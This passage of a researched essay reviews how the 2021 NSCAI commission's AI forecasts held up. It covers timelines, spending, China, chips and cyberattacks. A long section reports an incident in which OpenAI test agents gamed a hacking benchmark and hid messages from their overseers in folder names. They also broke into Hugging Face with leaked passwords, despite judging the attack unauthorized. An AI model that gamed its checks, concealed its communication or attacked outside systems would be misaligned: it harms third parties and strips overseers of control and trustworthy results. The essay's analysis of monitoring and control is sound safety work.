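These are mostly software tasks with clear goals, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for many jobs, so the result does not show that AGI has arrived. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported that its median expert, using a demanding definition of AGI, still expected it around 2050 if it comes this century. The commissioners may therefore prove right about AGI itself. But they wrote of *breakthroughs* toward it, and within a few years models made large gains in the abilities the commissioners had listed as missing, such as carrying skills from one task to another.

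Few forecasters at the time did much better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers, taken together, gave an even chance that machines would outperform typical workers at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft in which she estimated an even chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution by about 2050. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, the median date for a weak form of general AI was still around 2040 at the end of 2021.

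One-year forecasts could also be far too low. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time could solve about 7 percent of them. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual figure was about 50 percent.

The commissioners' estimate was close to informed opinion, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing what most specialists missed. But they should have given a range rather than a single estimate. Cotra's draft gave a substantial chance that transformative AI would come by the mid-2030s, and a government can reasonably prepare for an unlikely but very important event.

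### Who paid for it

The federal government spent just under $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020. NSCAI wanted that to reach $32 billion in 2026, close to what the government spends on biomedical research, and warned that relying too heavily on companies "will not win this strategic competition".

Federal spending remained a small fraction of the commission's target, but companies invested anyway. CSIS puts private investment in American AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This was almost 23 times the commission's target for the year, though the comparison is loose because some of the buildings and chips this money pays for do work other than AI. Still, the commissioners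 had badly misjudged what companies would spend. They asked private firms to put $1 billion over five years into a consortium for AI research and education, and these four companies planned to spend that much about every twelve hours in 2026.

The commissioners also thought commercial research was too narrow because it concentrated on machine learning. It kept that focus, which has produced most of the progress since. They had a better argument about research that benefits everyone but earns little for the company that does it. CSIS gives interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as examples.

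### Who holds it

The commissioners predicted in their draft that AI would not belong to "only big states and big tech", but they also worried that large companies were absorbing the field. By their figures, 57 percent of new North American PhD graduates in AI and machine learning went into industry in 2019.

The commissioners were right to worry, since Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024. They were also partly right to expect wide diffusion, since anyone can download the weights of strong models from DeepSeek and other developers. But companies now hold back some of their models' most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, which the commissioners had not planned for. As a result, the public does not get the best technology at the same time as its makers.

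### The "AI-ready" military

The commissioners knew adoption would be hard, but their 2025 deadline was still too early. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined two of the foundations they had asked for. *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023) found that the department had not defined its AI workforce and so could not say how many AI workers it had or needed. These gaps existed even though the department had plenty of AI projects, at least 685 by an earlier GAO count.

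Both audits came about two years before the deadline, so they don't show what the department had achieved by then. Other evidence suggests that the department was late. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commissioners wanted the Pentagon's budget for AI research to reach $8 billion by 2025. The department asked for only about $1.8 billion for AI that year. It opened GenAI.mil, its site for commercial models, three weeks before the end of 2025. Most employees could then use AI, but the rules for assessing it were still a year and a half away.

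### China

The commission warned in its final report, quoted by ITPro, that China could become the world leader in AI in the next decade "if current trends do not change". Some commissioners, including Schmidt, thought China might overtake the United States within a few years, according to FedScoop.

The shorter forecast looks wrong so far, at least for the best models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index of tests. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best open model and said this put the model ahead of other open models. A country can lead in using AI without having the best model, so these scores don't show which country is ahead overall.

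The longer forecast runs until 2031 and is hard to test because it applied only if trends continued. Washington did change some of them by restricting chip sales, so a continued American lead would not prove the warning wrong. Some analysts still take the possibility of a Chinese lead seriously. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

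### Chips and cyberattacks

Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant, 110 miles from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Congress acted on this concern, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. Its newest manufacturing process is still in Taiwan, so the danger Schmidt and Work described remains.

The commissioners were also right about hacking. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* predicted faster, stealthier and more automated cyberattacks, and noted that some AI tools could already find flaws in software. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

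The commissioners wanted AI to help defend networks but warned that it could not protect badly built systems. Experts still give similar advice. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for better software and basic security across society, and predicts that limits on models and chips will buy time but not last. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that organizations strengthen their defenses within months.

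### Stolen and copied models

NSCAI's commissioners partly foresaw the theft of models. They listed "stealing" among the ways to attack an AI system and described "model replication", in which an outsider builds a copy. They also cited a survey that found only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

American and Chinese companies have since come into dispute over the copying of AI models. In distillation, an outsider sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, without access to the first model's weights. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation attacks. The institute has close ties to Trump's administration and wants a tougher policy on China, but the reports come from the companies.

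The commissioners' remedies would have missed most of this. They proposed a framework for protecting government AI systems, along with teams that would test those systems by attacking them, but the most valuable models belong to companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer without internet access but could get software packages from a shared server.

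The agents had already learned to misuse that server during training. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got the server to send a request to the internet on its behalf. Heavy use by agents crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI's engineers rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know what it meant. They let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

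OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, including Cotra, the forecaster whose 2020 draft had pointed to 2050. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

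About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers and then spread through its network. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make the check they expected, so the attack did not help them.

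Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined to help their "peers" and because they expected it to help them cheat. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and continued.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers.

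OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents were reward hacking, which OpenAI illustrated with the boat-racing program from 2016. OpenAI also temporarily lost control of them. For more than a week, nobody corrected the agents because nobody understood what they were doing, though OpenAI could still stop them once it understood.

The evidence is limited because the outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of activity, and let the company remove confidential details. OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards for the test, and the model that led the attack was never meant for release, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products behave this way. But it was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR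 had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results.

### Would the proposals of 2021 have helped?

Most of the commission's safety measures would not have applied to this attack. The commissioners wanted agencies to test systems thoroughly before using them, but the attack happened during a test. Their rules covered systems the government builds or buys, while OpenAI was evaluating its own models. They proposed automatic tripwires to stop weapons from escalating a conflict, but nothing similar for a research laboratory. A rule that cut off every agent as soon as one reached the internet might have ended the problem in May.

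The commissioners' most useful idea was monitoring for anomalies. An alert about unusual use of passwords led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July, eight days after they began running commands at Hugging Face. OpenAI now plans to use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. The commissioners' proposed center for sharing information about cyberattacks might also have helped the two companies share their findings sooner, but only if someone at OpenAI had suspected its own models.

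The commission's unfunded call for research on value alignment was its most relevant recommendation to the incident, but more research might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already employed many people who knew about reward hacking and had spent years trying to reduce it.

### Proposals never carried out

| Proposal | What happened instead |
|---|---|
| Digital Service Academy | In 2022 Congress gave the name "academy" to a Pentagon scholarship program for students at existing colleges |
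| National Reserve Digital Corps | The Army made four technology executives part-time officers |
| National Technology Foundation | The National Science Foundation opened a technology directorate in 2022 |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | No permanent council; a temporary Super Intelligence Force since October 2026 |

The scholarship program trains people for government work, but it can't replace a new university. The technology directorate has the same aim as the foundation, to turn research into products, but lacks the independence the commissioners considered essential.

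Cheaper proposals did better. The commission wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes, and the number grew from seven in 2020 to 25 by 2023. The government also opened a center on foreign propaganda in 2022, as the commission had urged, but the director of national intelligence moved to dismantle it in 2025.

### How the commissioners judge their work

None of the commissioners seems to have published a point-by-point review of the report. AI Today, the promotional magazine about SCSP, claims that the commissioners "transformed the ways in which Washington" understood AI. The laws that adopted their advice partly support this claim, but the magazine had an incentive to praise them.

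Schmidt has changed his forecast without saying much about the old one. In April 2025 he told an SCSP audience that he expected AGI within three to five years. That August he and Selina Xu, a researcher in his office, wrote in The New York Times that nobody knew how soon AGI would come and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was distracting the country from using the AI it already had.
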